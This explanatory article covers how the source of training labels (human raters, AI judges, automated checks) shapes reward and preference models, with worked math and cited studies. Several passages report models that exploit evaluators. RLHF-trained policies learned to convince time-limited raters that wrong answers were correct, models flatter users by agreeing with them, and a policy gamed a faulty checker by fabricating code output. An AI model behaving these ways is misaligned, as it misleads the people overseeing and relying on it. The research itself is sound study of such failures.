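# How the source of training labels shapes learned reward and quality models for AI outputs

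## From a label to a learned evaluator

A learned evaluator is a model trained on labelled examples to score or classify an AI system's outputs. Developers use these evaluators because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer and no workforce could read every output that a training run generates.

Evaluators have different names depending on their use. A reward model gives a score that a developer uses to train another model or to select among its outputs. A preference model learns from comparisons and predicts which of two outputs people or judges will prefer. A quality classifier assigns an output to a class, such as correct or incorrect, acceptable or harmful. One network can fit several of these descriptions. For example, a preference model becomes a reward model when a developer uses its score to train another model.

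A label's source is the person, model, event or procedure that produced it. The developer wants the evaluator to measure a target quality, such as correctness or helpfulness. The label records something related but distinct, such as a choice, a click or a passed test.

### One pair of answers

Two answers sampled from a language model for the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" might differ in length and accuracy. Answer A explains in 100 words that the Sun always lights half of the Moon and that people on Earth see a changing share of the lit half. Answer B is 300 words long. It praises the question and gets most of the geometry right, but then wrongly says that the Earth's shadow causes the crescent.

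A rater sees two answers side by side and marks a point on a scale. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an early eight-point scale that allowed no ties. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference, so a slight preference and a strong one both become the same record of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The chosen answer may itself be wrong, just less wrong than the rejected one. As *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, a preference label records which answer won but not why, so a reward model can reproduce an unwanted tendency in the judgements without anyone seeing what drives it.

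The developer adds a small layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. The model scores A and B separately, and training adjusts its weights so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. According to Lambert, most practitioners go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how trained evaluators are used to select fine-tuning data, to train a policy (the model that produces the outputs) and to rank candidate answers at the time of use. Policy training is the most demanding of these uses, because the policy keeps producing answers that no rater has seen. It normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of one answer relative to another by exp(d/λ),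 where d is the first answer's score minus the second's and λ is the strength of the penalty. Small score differences can therefore have large effects when λ is small.

### Three losses

A loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For comparisons, the usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired contests. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

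P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores. A Bradley–Terry evaluator therefore has no built-in threshold for telling a pair of good answers from a pair of bad ones.

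For classes, the loss is cross-entropy. The label y is 1 or 0, the evaluator gives a probability h that it is 1, and

loss = −[y log h + (1 − y) log(1 − h)]

Developers apply this to whole answers, to each token of a solution, or to each reasoning step. For numerical ratings, the loss is squared error, (r − s)², where s is the rating. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering the squared error also lowers an upper bound on how badly the evaluator misorders pairs.

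With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit anything, cross-entropy yields the share of outputs of a given description that are labeled 1, and squared error yields their average rating. The Bradley–Terry loss yields the log-odds that the label source picks A over B, provided that its choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. The target quality affects these results only through the labels, and each label source comes with its own assumption about how its labels relate to that quality.

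| Label source | What the developer observes | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | A choice, rating or comment | The rater recognises the target quality and reports it |
| AI judge | A verdict written by a language model | The verdict follows the stated criteria |
| User or audience | Thumbs, clicks, votes, continued use | People react to the target quality and not to something else |
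| Checked answer | A match with a reference, or a passed test | The check is right, and a right result means good work |
| Solution step | A mark on the step, or how often continuations from it succeed | Sound steps lead to right answers and unsound ones do not |
| Cluster of a model's own answers | The answer that most samples share | The commonest answer is the correct one |
| Rule about production | Which model or instruction produced the text | The way of making it fixes its quality |

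The last four rows mostly yield derived labels, which a procedure computes from something other than a direct judgement of the output.

### Random error

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what the Bradley–Terry model assumes about rater error. Each rater sees the true value of each answer plus a private error, and picks the answer with the larger total. If the difference between the two errors follows the same logistic distribution for every pair, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model therefore allows for random label error, such as a misclick, which is unrelated to the content of the answers, but not for systematic label error, which depends on a feature of the output.

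Consider the slip first. Raters would prefer A to B with probability p, and then something reverses the label with probability e, whatever the answers contain. A recorded win for A comes about in two ways: A won and the label stood, with probability (1 − e)p, or B won and the label flipped, with probability e(1 − p). The sum is

p′ = e + (1 − 2e)p

and subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). As long as e is below one half, whichever answer was ahead stays ahead, by a smaller margin. At exactly one half the labels carry no information, and above it they point the wrong way.

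The scores shrink too, though unevenly. With a quarter of labels flipped:

| True preference for A | Recorded preference | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 74.5% | 4.60 | 1.07 |

However clear a preference is, the learned gap cannot exceed log((1 − e)/e), which is 1.10 here. Picking the best of several answers requires only the right order, which Sun and colleagues argue is all a reward model needs to provide. Policy training under a penalty also depends on the size of the gaps. Halving every gap has the same effect there as doubling λ, so a developer can compensate by weakening the penalty. Uneven shrinkage is harder to undo, because a clear win and an overwhelming one now produce nearly the same gap.

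Flipped probabilities no longer fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores exactly, so the trained model only approximates them. If every output is compared with every other equally often, the fitted scores rank outputs by their share of wins (the Borda count), and uniform flipping does not change that ranking.

Class labels follow the same algebra, but with two error rates instead of one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) defines ρ⁺ as the chance that a wrong output is labeled "correct" and ρ⁻ as the chance that a correct output is labeled "wrong". With "correct" coded as 1 and "wrong" as 0, the expected label is ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) times the true label. This again preserves the ranking of outputs as long as 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is positive, but the original cut-off may no longer be right. If ρ⁺ = 0.05 and ρ⁻ = 0.40, outputs that are correct 80% of the time are labeled "correct" only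 49% of the time, so a classifier with a cut-off of one half rejects them. For ratings, noise that averages zero leaves the expected rating unchanged.

All this assumes plentiful data, but preference data are sparse. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset compares each answer only once, so errors can't be averaged out over repeated labels. Instead, the network uses the same weights for every answer, which in effect pools the labels of answers with similar features. Errors unrelated to any feature then cancel out, unless the network memorises individual examples.

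Experiments support this reasonably well. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained evaluators from four base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The evaluators kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities clustered closer to one half, as the formula implies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge to label up to 300,000 pairs for much smaller evaluators. The gain from optimising against those evaluators grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, until the limit on drift became binding. The same relationship held with noisy labels. In their theory, noise can affect the constant factor, so a developer with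 noisy labels may need more of them for the same gain.

That noise was more realistic than a fixed flip rate, because raters err more often on close pairs than on obvious ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models this with a temperature that divides every quality difference. Doubling the temperature lowers raters' accuracy from 90% to 75% on one pair, but only from 99% to 91% on an easier pair. A constant flip rate that also lowered accuracy on the first pair to 75% would lower it to 81% on the second. An error rate therefore depends on both the raters and the pairs, and a rate measured on hard pairs is a poor estimate of the rate on easy ones.

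### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Random error also gets into the test set. Suppose an evaluator picks the better answer 90% of the time, and a random 25% of the test labels are wrong. The evaluator agrees with a label when both are right (0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025). Its measured accuracy is therefore 70%, and even a perfect evaluator would score only 75%.

The formula for flipped preferences also applies here, with true accuracy a in place of p. Solving for a gives a = (measured − e)/(1 − 2e). A rise in measured accuracy from 70% to 72% on this test means a rise in true accuracy from 90% to 94%, so differences that look trivial on a leaderboard may not be.

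The label error rate e is hard to know. Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement between annotators on general instruction tasks. If every pair has one right answer and two raters err independently at the same rate, 73% agreement implies that each errs about 16% of the time, which would put the ceiling near 84%. Both assumptions are doubtful in practice. The ceiling also assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent of the labels' errors, so an evaluator that beats it by more than sampling luck must share some of the labels' mistakes.

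### Systematic error

Return to the Moon. Say that answer A has quality 2.0 and answer B, with its false claim about the shadow, has 1.5. Raters who judged quality alone would choose A 62% of the time, because σ(0.5) = 0.62. But these raters are a little impressed by length, and what they respond to is

quality + b × length

with b = 0.5 per hundred words. A now stands at 2.5 and B at 3.0, so the raters choose B 62% of the time.

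More data does not help the evaluator separate quality from the mistake. With ten thousand such pairs, the learned gap is around 0.5 in B's favour, and with ten million it is almost exactly 0.5. The evaluator has learned the sum of the two because the labels contain only that sum, with nothing to distinguish its parts.

Held-out labels from the same raters are misleading here. An evaluator that has learned the raters' preference for length picks B and agrees with 62% of the held-out labels, while one that measures quality perfectly picks A and agrees with only 38%. A developer who keeps the evaluator that does best on held-out data will therefore discard the better one. Telling the two apart requires evidence that doesn't come from these raters' labels, such as tests on answers rewritten to a different length with the same content.

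Real benchmarks have this problem. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested predictors that read only the surface form of the texts on five public label sets. The predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot comparisons. Attempts to balance length can backfire. In RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the right answer had to be no longer than the wrong one, so the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs.

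Evaluators can also favor a feature more than their raters do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features that preference models over-rely on and found them unevenly spread between chosen and rejected answers in widely used training data. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and at −0.12 with human preferences. The algebra above doesn't cover this effect, because there the evaluator only inherits b. A model can easily learn to favor a feature that happens to accompany winning answers, whether or not raters care about it.

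The lean need not affect every rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If a fraction f of labels comes from stressed raters, and stress moves their preference by δ, the pooled preference moves by fδ. Collecting more labels at the same f and δ does not reduce this shift. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, a score gap of 0.12. With λ at 0.1, that gap changes the policy's odds by a factor of about 3.3. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such an effect in preference data, but the same arithmetic applies to any lean that part of a workforce shares.

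The effect of such an error on a policy is better documented. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on decimal sums and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. Random errors mostly slowed training. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below its normal level. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model began writing code and making up its output. Systematic rejections of correct answers did much less harm, since the model could learn to avoid the format that triggered them. These runs used no learned evaluator, so they don't show how readily one would have picked up the pattern. They do show that an overall error rate predicts little about the effect on training. Over-optimisation, in which target quality falls while the score rises, requires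 an error that the policy can find and repeat.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, labels are reliable when they agree across raters or across repeated judgements by the same rater, and valid when they track the target quality. Random error lowers both reliability and validity. Systematic error lowers validity but can raise reliability.

When raters share a bias, they can agree more with each other while their ratings track quality less closely. Suppose quality and length vary independently, each with variance 1, and a rating equals quality plus b times length plus random noise of variance 1. If raters ignore length (b = 0), two ratings of the same answer correlate at 0.50, and a rating correlates with quality at 0.71. If they weigh length as heavily as quality (b = 1), the correlation between ratings rises to 0.67 because the raters share a preference for length, but the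 correlation with quality falls to 0.58. Averaging over a large panel pushes the correlation between panel averages towards 1 in both cases. The average's correlation with quality also approaches 1 if raters ignore length, but it levels off at 0.71 if b = 1.

High agreement between annotators shows that a dataset's labels are reliable, but not that they are valid. A manager who drops raters for disagreeing with the majority may be selecting for a bias that the majority shares. AI judges, language models that grade or compare outputs, can also be very reliable without being valid. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 of them and found that high consistency on repeated runs often hid a severe bias towards an answer's position on the page. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At settings where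 the judges kept their verdict after about 95% of irrelevant edits, they changed it after only 32% of the edits that changed the correct verdict.

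## Human raters and the errors in their judgements

To collect human labels, a developer hires people, tells them what to look for, sets how long they have for each item and checks their work. Each of these steps makes some judgements more likely than others.

### Hiring, instructing and checking raters

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the process at OpenAI. The researchers sent prompts with four possible continuations to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, whose workers picked the best one. The researchers gave the workers written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. To measure agreement, they had five different workers answer the same query for 5% of the queries. Examples like these favour workers who judge as the researchers do. That helps if the researchers recognise the target quality,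 but it also passes on whatever they overlook.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and accepted only native English speakers with a 100% approval rating on earlier tasks. A perfect record suggests that a worker is careful and compliant, but not necessarily that they know the subject. As an attention check, the researchers planted answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated the planted answer lower over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the prompts, but a worker can pass this check without verifying any facts.

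Qualification tests can be more demanding. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) hired people with a software engineering background and a computer science degree, then tested them on eight pairs of code snippets. Applicants had to say, for example, which snippet had more comments or higher computational complexity, and only those with a perfect score could continue. This suited a study of personal taste because the test selects people who can see the relevant difference, regardless of which snippet they prefer. A developer who instead admits raters for matching a reference set of preferences selects for agreement with whoever made the set.

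When guidelines are loose, some disagreement arises because raters apply different definitions. Raters for Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset from 2022, had no strict definitions of "helpful" and "harmless", according to *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024). Tighter guidelines should raise agreement, but the labels would then reflect the definitions of whoever wrote the guidelines.

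Checking an answer takes time, so raters look for shortcuts. Ziegler's team told workers to penalise inaccurate summaries but said nothing about copying. Some workers apparently used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since a sentence lifted from the article is unlikely to misstate it. The trained model became a "smart copier", which copied whole sentences and skipped irrelevant openings. Workers preferred its summaries even to human-written ones, though not to a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. The workers' shortcut may not fully explain the model's copying, because copying is also an easy way to be accurate.

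### How often raters agree

Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on four-way comparisons of sentiment and summaries, and they agreed with Scale's workers even less often. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives newer figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several raters per pair.

| Task | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four texts (Ziegler and colleagues) | Researchers with each other | About 60% |
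| Best of four texts (Ziegler and colleagues) | Researchers with Scale workers | 38% on sentiment, 46% on summaries |
| Better of two answers, MultiPref (*Diverging Preferences*) | Four per pair | Weighted kappa 0.268; preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs |
| Better of two answers, HelpSteer2 (*Diverging Preferences*) | Three to five per pair | Weighted kappa 0.389; preferences diverged on 24% of pairs |
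| Is this error present? (Hosking and colleagues) | Five duplicate annotations on 200 pairs | Gwet's AC1 from 0.64 (factual errors) to 0.94 (refusals) |
| Which code do you prefer, 0 to 5? (Mokhova and colleagues) | Three experts per pair | Average difference of 1.74 points |

Kappa and AC1 measure agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers' 60% agreement with each other needs a similar correction, because random guessing among four options gives 25%. Rescaled so that chance is 0, it becomes (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47, and their agreement with the workers becomes 0.17 and 0.28. The newer figures fall in the same low range. The measures aren't interchangeable, since weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and the tasks differ too, but there is no evidence here that raters now agree much more than they did in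 2019. The AC1 scores fit the earlier point about effort, since refusals are easy to spot and factual errors take work to find.

In the code study, experts agreed only slightly more than people rating at random would. The study used 2,944 pairs of Python solutions to the same problem, with the two solutions in each pair differing in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. Two people choosing uniformly at random from the six-point scale would differ by 1.94 points on average. The experts differed by 1.74 overall and by 1.93 on commenting. They had all shown that they could tell heavily commented code from sparsely commented code, so their disagreement probably reflects different preferences rather than mistakes. An evaluator trained on their average ratings would predict few of the experts' individual preferences well.

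Mokhova and colleagues also had five language models rate the pairs. GPT-5 mini came closest to the experts' overall spread of ratings, but on individual pairs its ratings were 1.85 points from the experts' average, further than those of three of the other four models. The experts' figure of 1.74 is a distance between individuals, which tends to be larger than a distance from an average, so the two figures can't be compared directly. A model can therefore roughly match the overall spread of human ratings and still predict poorly which code people prefer in a given case.

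### Experts and crowd workers

Each of the 10,461 comparisons in the MultiPref dataset has four labels on a five-point scale, two from ordinary crowd workers and two from screened experts. The compared responses come from six models.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts on an item gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. With only two raters per group, a "majority" on those items depends on a tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and one group called a tie on the other 14.4%. Across the whole dataset, the groups picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

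These figures alone don't show that experts and crowd workers have different preferences. If all raters came from a single population in which 80% of people prefer answer A, two random pairs of raters would still pick opposite winners in 11% of the cases where each pair agreed internally. Interpreting the 9.2% requires knowing how often two pairs of experts reverse each other, and MultiPref has only one pair of experts per item.

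Jha also ran three AI judges on the same data, which provides somewhat better evidence. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The groups therefore seem to differ, in taste or in how noisy their labels are. Jha first attributed the gap to noise, then withdrew that explanation because the judges least affected by the order of the answers showed the smallest gap.

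Both groups' labels put the six models in the same order, but some were close enough to swap places. Four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were under 3 percentage points, and when Jha resampled the items, at least one model changed places 28% of the time. For a ten-model ranking, Jha estimates that changing the rater group would alter the order 86% of the time.

Jha suspects that reversed labels affect reward models more than rankings, since reward models train on every individual label rather than on averages. But random reversals should largely cancel out, as the previous section explained, so the damage depends on how many reversals are tied to a feature of the answers. Jha did not test this by training a separate reward model on each group's labels.

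Individual labels are worth keeping because agreement between raters can indicate how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) used agreement among the four MultiPref raters to estimate preference strength, and trained reward models to give larger score gaps to pairs with more agreement. The models' accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test set, was 3.0 percentage points higher than that of a standard Bradley–Terry model. Using response time to estimate strength did not help, although people tend to decide faster when a preference is strong. MultiPref raters also had to record the strength of their preferences and their reasons, which may have made response time a less reliable signal.

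### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues examined what a single quality score leaves out. One group of crowd workers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. Workers also marked answers the researchers had planted as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that people first form a general impression, which then affects how they judge each error.

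In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about tone, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. They collected 1,500 outputs and checked 300 of them themselves for each error type. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

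Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality, at 0.68. This doesn't show which causes which, since a good answer may seem confident because it is good. The experiment on tone is stronger evidence, though it relies on the researchers' own fact-checking, which they admit was not strictly unbiased.

An evaluator can easily learn this error because tone is visible in the text of every answer, whereas recognising a false claim requires knowledge. It is less clear whether the error carries through to trained policies. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B with Cohere's Command 52B. Meta trained Llama with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a reward model learned from human labels, while Command had no such training. Llama was more assertive at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers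 call this evidence preliminary.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, typically by agreeing with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic-HH on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human rater's choice from those features. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

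Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer would win. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. In a more direct test, people and preference models usually preferred a truthful correction, but sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake.

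However, the regression does not account for the fact that users are often right, in which case agreeing with them is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by having a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. Its measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

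| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In Anthropic-HH, the source of the earlier result, the preference for agreement is much weaker on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. This makes it less plausible that raters simply like flattery. Chatbot Arena looks worse. Its raters are members of the public who vote on answers to their own questions, so they may be judging answers about their own conduct. HH's crowd workers only imagined having written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of values. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the type of rater can't fully explain the differences between them.

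The grader may itself introduce errors. It matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items, and results from two other graders pointed in the same overall direction.

Even sensible labels can mislead an evaluator. If most users in a dataset are right, responses that agree with them tend to deserve to win, and the evaluator may learn to favor agreement even when the user is wrong. Stricter raters would not solve this problem, because the raters have made no mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training.

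### Too little time to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when raters can't fully check an answer. They used RLHF to train language models on QuALITY (questions about long passages) and APPS (programming problems), then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people approved, rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but answers that looked right earned reward whether or not they were correct.

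The previous section treated the false positive rate, ρ⁺, as a constant. These results suggest that it depends on the policy as well as the raters, and rises as the policy learns to produce wrong answers that raters accept. A developer who measures label error on the untrained model's outputs will therefore underestimate the error later in training.

Collecting new labels during training may not correct for raters' errors. When Ziegler and colleagues did this on one summarisation dataset, workers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained only on labels collected at the start. But those workers came from the same company that had supplied the labels. The researchers call this kind of evaluation "perilous", since a policy that exploits the raters' habits will also do well with them in the final test.

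### An audit of Anthropic-HH

Yeh and colleagues used a committee of eight highly ranked reward models to try to find the bad labels in Anthropic-HH. Each model scored both answers in a pair. All eight agreed with the original rater's choice on 37% of pairs, four to seven on another 37%, one to three on 19%, and none on 7%. In one pair from the last group, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred an answer that advised talking to the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

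To find out why labels and models disagreed, the researchers drew 40 pairs from each of these four groups and had three new annotators judge them. The annotators explained their choices and could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The table gives the share of each cause within three kinds of problem case.

| Cause | No model agreed with the label | Both answers bad | New annotators disagreed |
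|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Outright mistakes dominate only the first column, which covers at most 40 pairs, all ones where the new annotators had also rejected the original label. In the other columns, the difficulty comes more from the choice raters were asked to make. A rater who must choose between two harmful answers has little to go on, and a question about travel plans has no single best answer for everyone.

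The committee's models were also trained on preference data. If they share a bias toward long or agreeable answers, they will outvote a rater who correctly preferred a shorter or less agreeable one. Eight models that each erred independently on a quarter of pairs would all reject a correct label about once in 65,000 cases, but if they all made the same errors, they would do so once in four. The true rate depends on how much their training data and base models overlap, which can't be inferred from a unanimous vote.

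The new annotators offer a partial answer, since they too tended to reject the labels that no model agreed with. The tests of the cleaned data are less independent. Yeh and colleagues reversed those labels, removed the low-agreement pairs from the harmlessness data, and trained Llama-3-8B on the result. It won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with a model trained on the original data, but the judge was GPT-4o, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the committee. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was apparently tested on its own version of the data. If so, part of the rise came from removing hard cases.

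### The same rater, asked twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether a label always reflects an opinion the rater already holds. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that many people give nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

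The same person sometimes gives different scores to near-identical items, as two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale show. In PRISM, people rate chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. Researchers used text similarity to find near-identical items that one person had rated more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

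Among 44 PRISM cases where identical text received scores at least 15 points apart, the researchers classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, and the classification is the researchers' own. An absolute score may also depend on what else the rater has just read, which would make the greeting example less strange. As the researchers acknowledge, choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, so the rates may not carry over to pairwise labels.

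Inattention doesn't seem to fully explain raters' inconsistency, since inconsistencies remained among those who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits also did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't easily screen for it at recruitment.

More consistent raters in PluriHarms also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency and won't average out. Another possible reading is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for severe raters. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

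The effect of inconsistent ratings on the evaluator depends on the kind of inconsistency. If a rater picks A three times out of four, the Bradley–Terry model can treat this as a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. If a rater has no opinion and picks at random, the result is random label error, which mostly increases the amount of data needed. A preference that changes with the wording is worse, because the evaluator can learn to respond to the wording.

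Developers could measure some of this by having raters judge a small share of items twice. For example, if raters repeat 80% of their own choices, two people with identical tastes and independent slips should also agree about 80% of the time. If they actually agree 73% of the time, the 7-point gap reflects lasting differences between people. Repetition won't catch every problem, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will look consistent, as will one who always takes it to mean comforting.

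## Scores, comparisons, rubrics and written feedback

Two developers can show the same rater the same outputs and get different training data if they ask different questions. In the earlier example about the Moon, answer A is short and correct, while answer B is long and wrongly attributes the crescent to the Earth's shadow. A careful rater might judge them as follows in five formats.

| Format | Possible label | What it leaves out | Usual loss |
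|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | A: 4, B: 3 | Reasons, and differences too small for the scale | Squared error |
| Pairwise choice | A | The size of the gap, and whether either answer is good | Bradley–Terry |
| Choice with strength | A, slightly better | Whether either answer is good | Bradley–Terry with a margin or weight |
| Rubric | Mentions the lit half: both. Mentions the changing view: both. No false claims: A only | Anything the criteria don't mention | Cross-entropy on each criterion, or squared error on the total |
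| Written critique | "B confuses phases with eclipses" | Anything the rater didn't write down, often including a number | Cross-entropy on the words |

Scores let a developer set a threshold, such as keeping only answers rated 4 or higher, but they depend on how each rater uses the scale. Suppose a rater's score is the answer's quality q plus a personal leniency c. In a comparison by the same rater, the leniency cancels out:

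(q(A) + c) − (q(B) + c) = q(A) − q(B)

When raters give scores, their leniency becomes part of the label. If leniency varies at random across the data, it only adds noise. But if lenient raters happen to get most of the cooking questions, the evaluator learns to give answers about cooking higher scores.

A rubric is converted to a score by adding up points. With one point per criterion, A gets 3 and B gets 2, but they would tie without the criterion about false claims. A developer can also skip the learned evaluator, have a language model check each criterion, and use the total directly as a reward. A language model trained on critiques learns to write them, but it must end each critique with a score or a winner to provide a usable reward.

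### When scores and choices contradict each other

A developer could collect fewer judgments by having answers scored and deriving pairwise choices from the scores, since five answers to one prompt need five scores but ten pairwise choices. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether choices derived this way match those made directly, using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of that year. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored single answers from 1 to 7 and separately picked the better of two answers or called them equal. The derived and direct results differed on 59.4% of 500 pairs for people and on 58% of 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

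Most of these conflicts were mild. People judged 45% of all pairs equal in one format but not in the other, which can easily happen when about 80% of answers score above 4 on a seven-point scale. They picked opposite winners in another 14%. Still, among the pairs where people picked a winner in both formats, the winners were opposite about a third of the time. Overall, the two formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs, not far above the 33% expected from two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of wins and ties.

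Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. On the pairwise task, a fourth annotator matched the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one of the two verdicts was "equal". GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent just as often, partly because the order of the answers affected its choices. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if its choice flipped.

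Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, separated the effect of label format from differences between raters. They recruited 33 people on a graduate computer science course to label 720 items from Anthropic-HH, with two people labelling each item. Each person scored the answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same answers in pairs.

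| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people, pairwise choices | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 |
| Two people, choices derived from scores | 54%, weighted kappa 0.38 |
| One person, pairwise choice against own scores | 60%, weighted kappa 0.50 |

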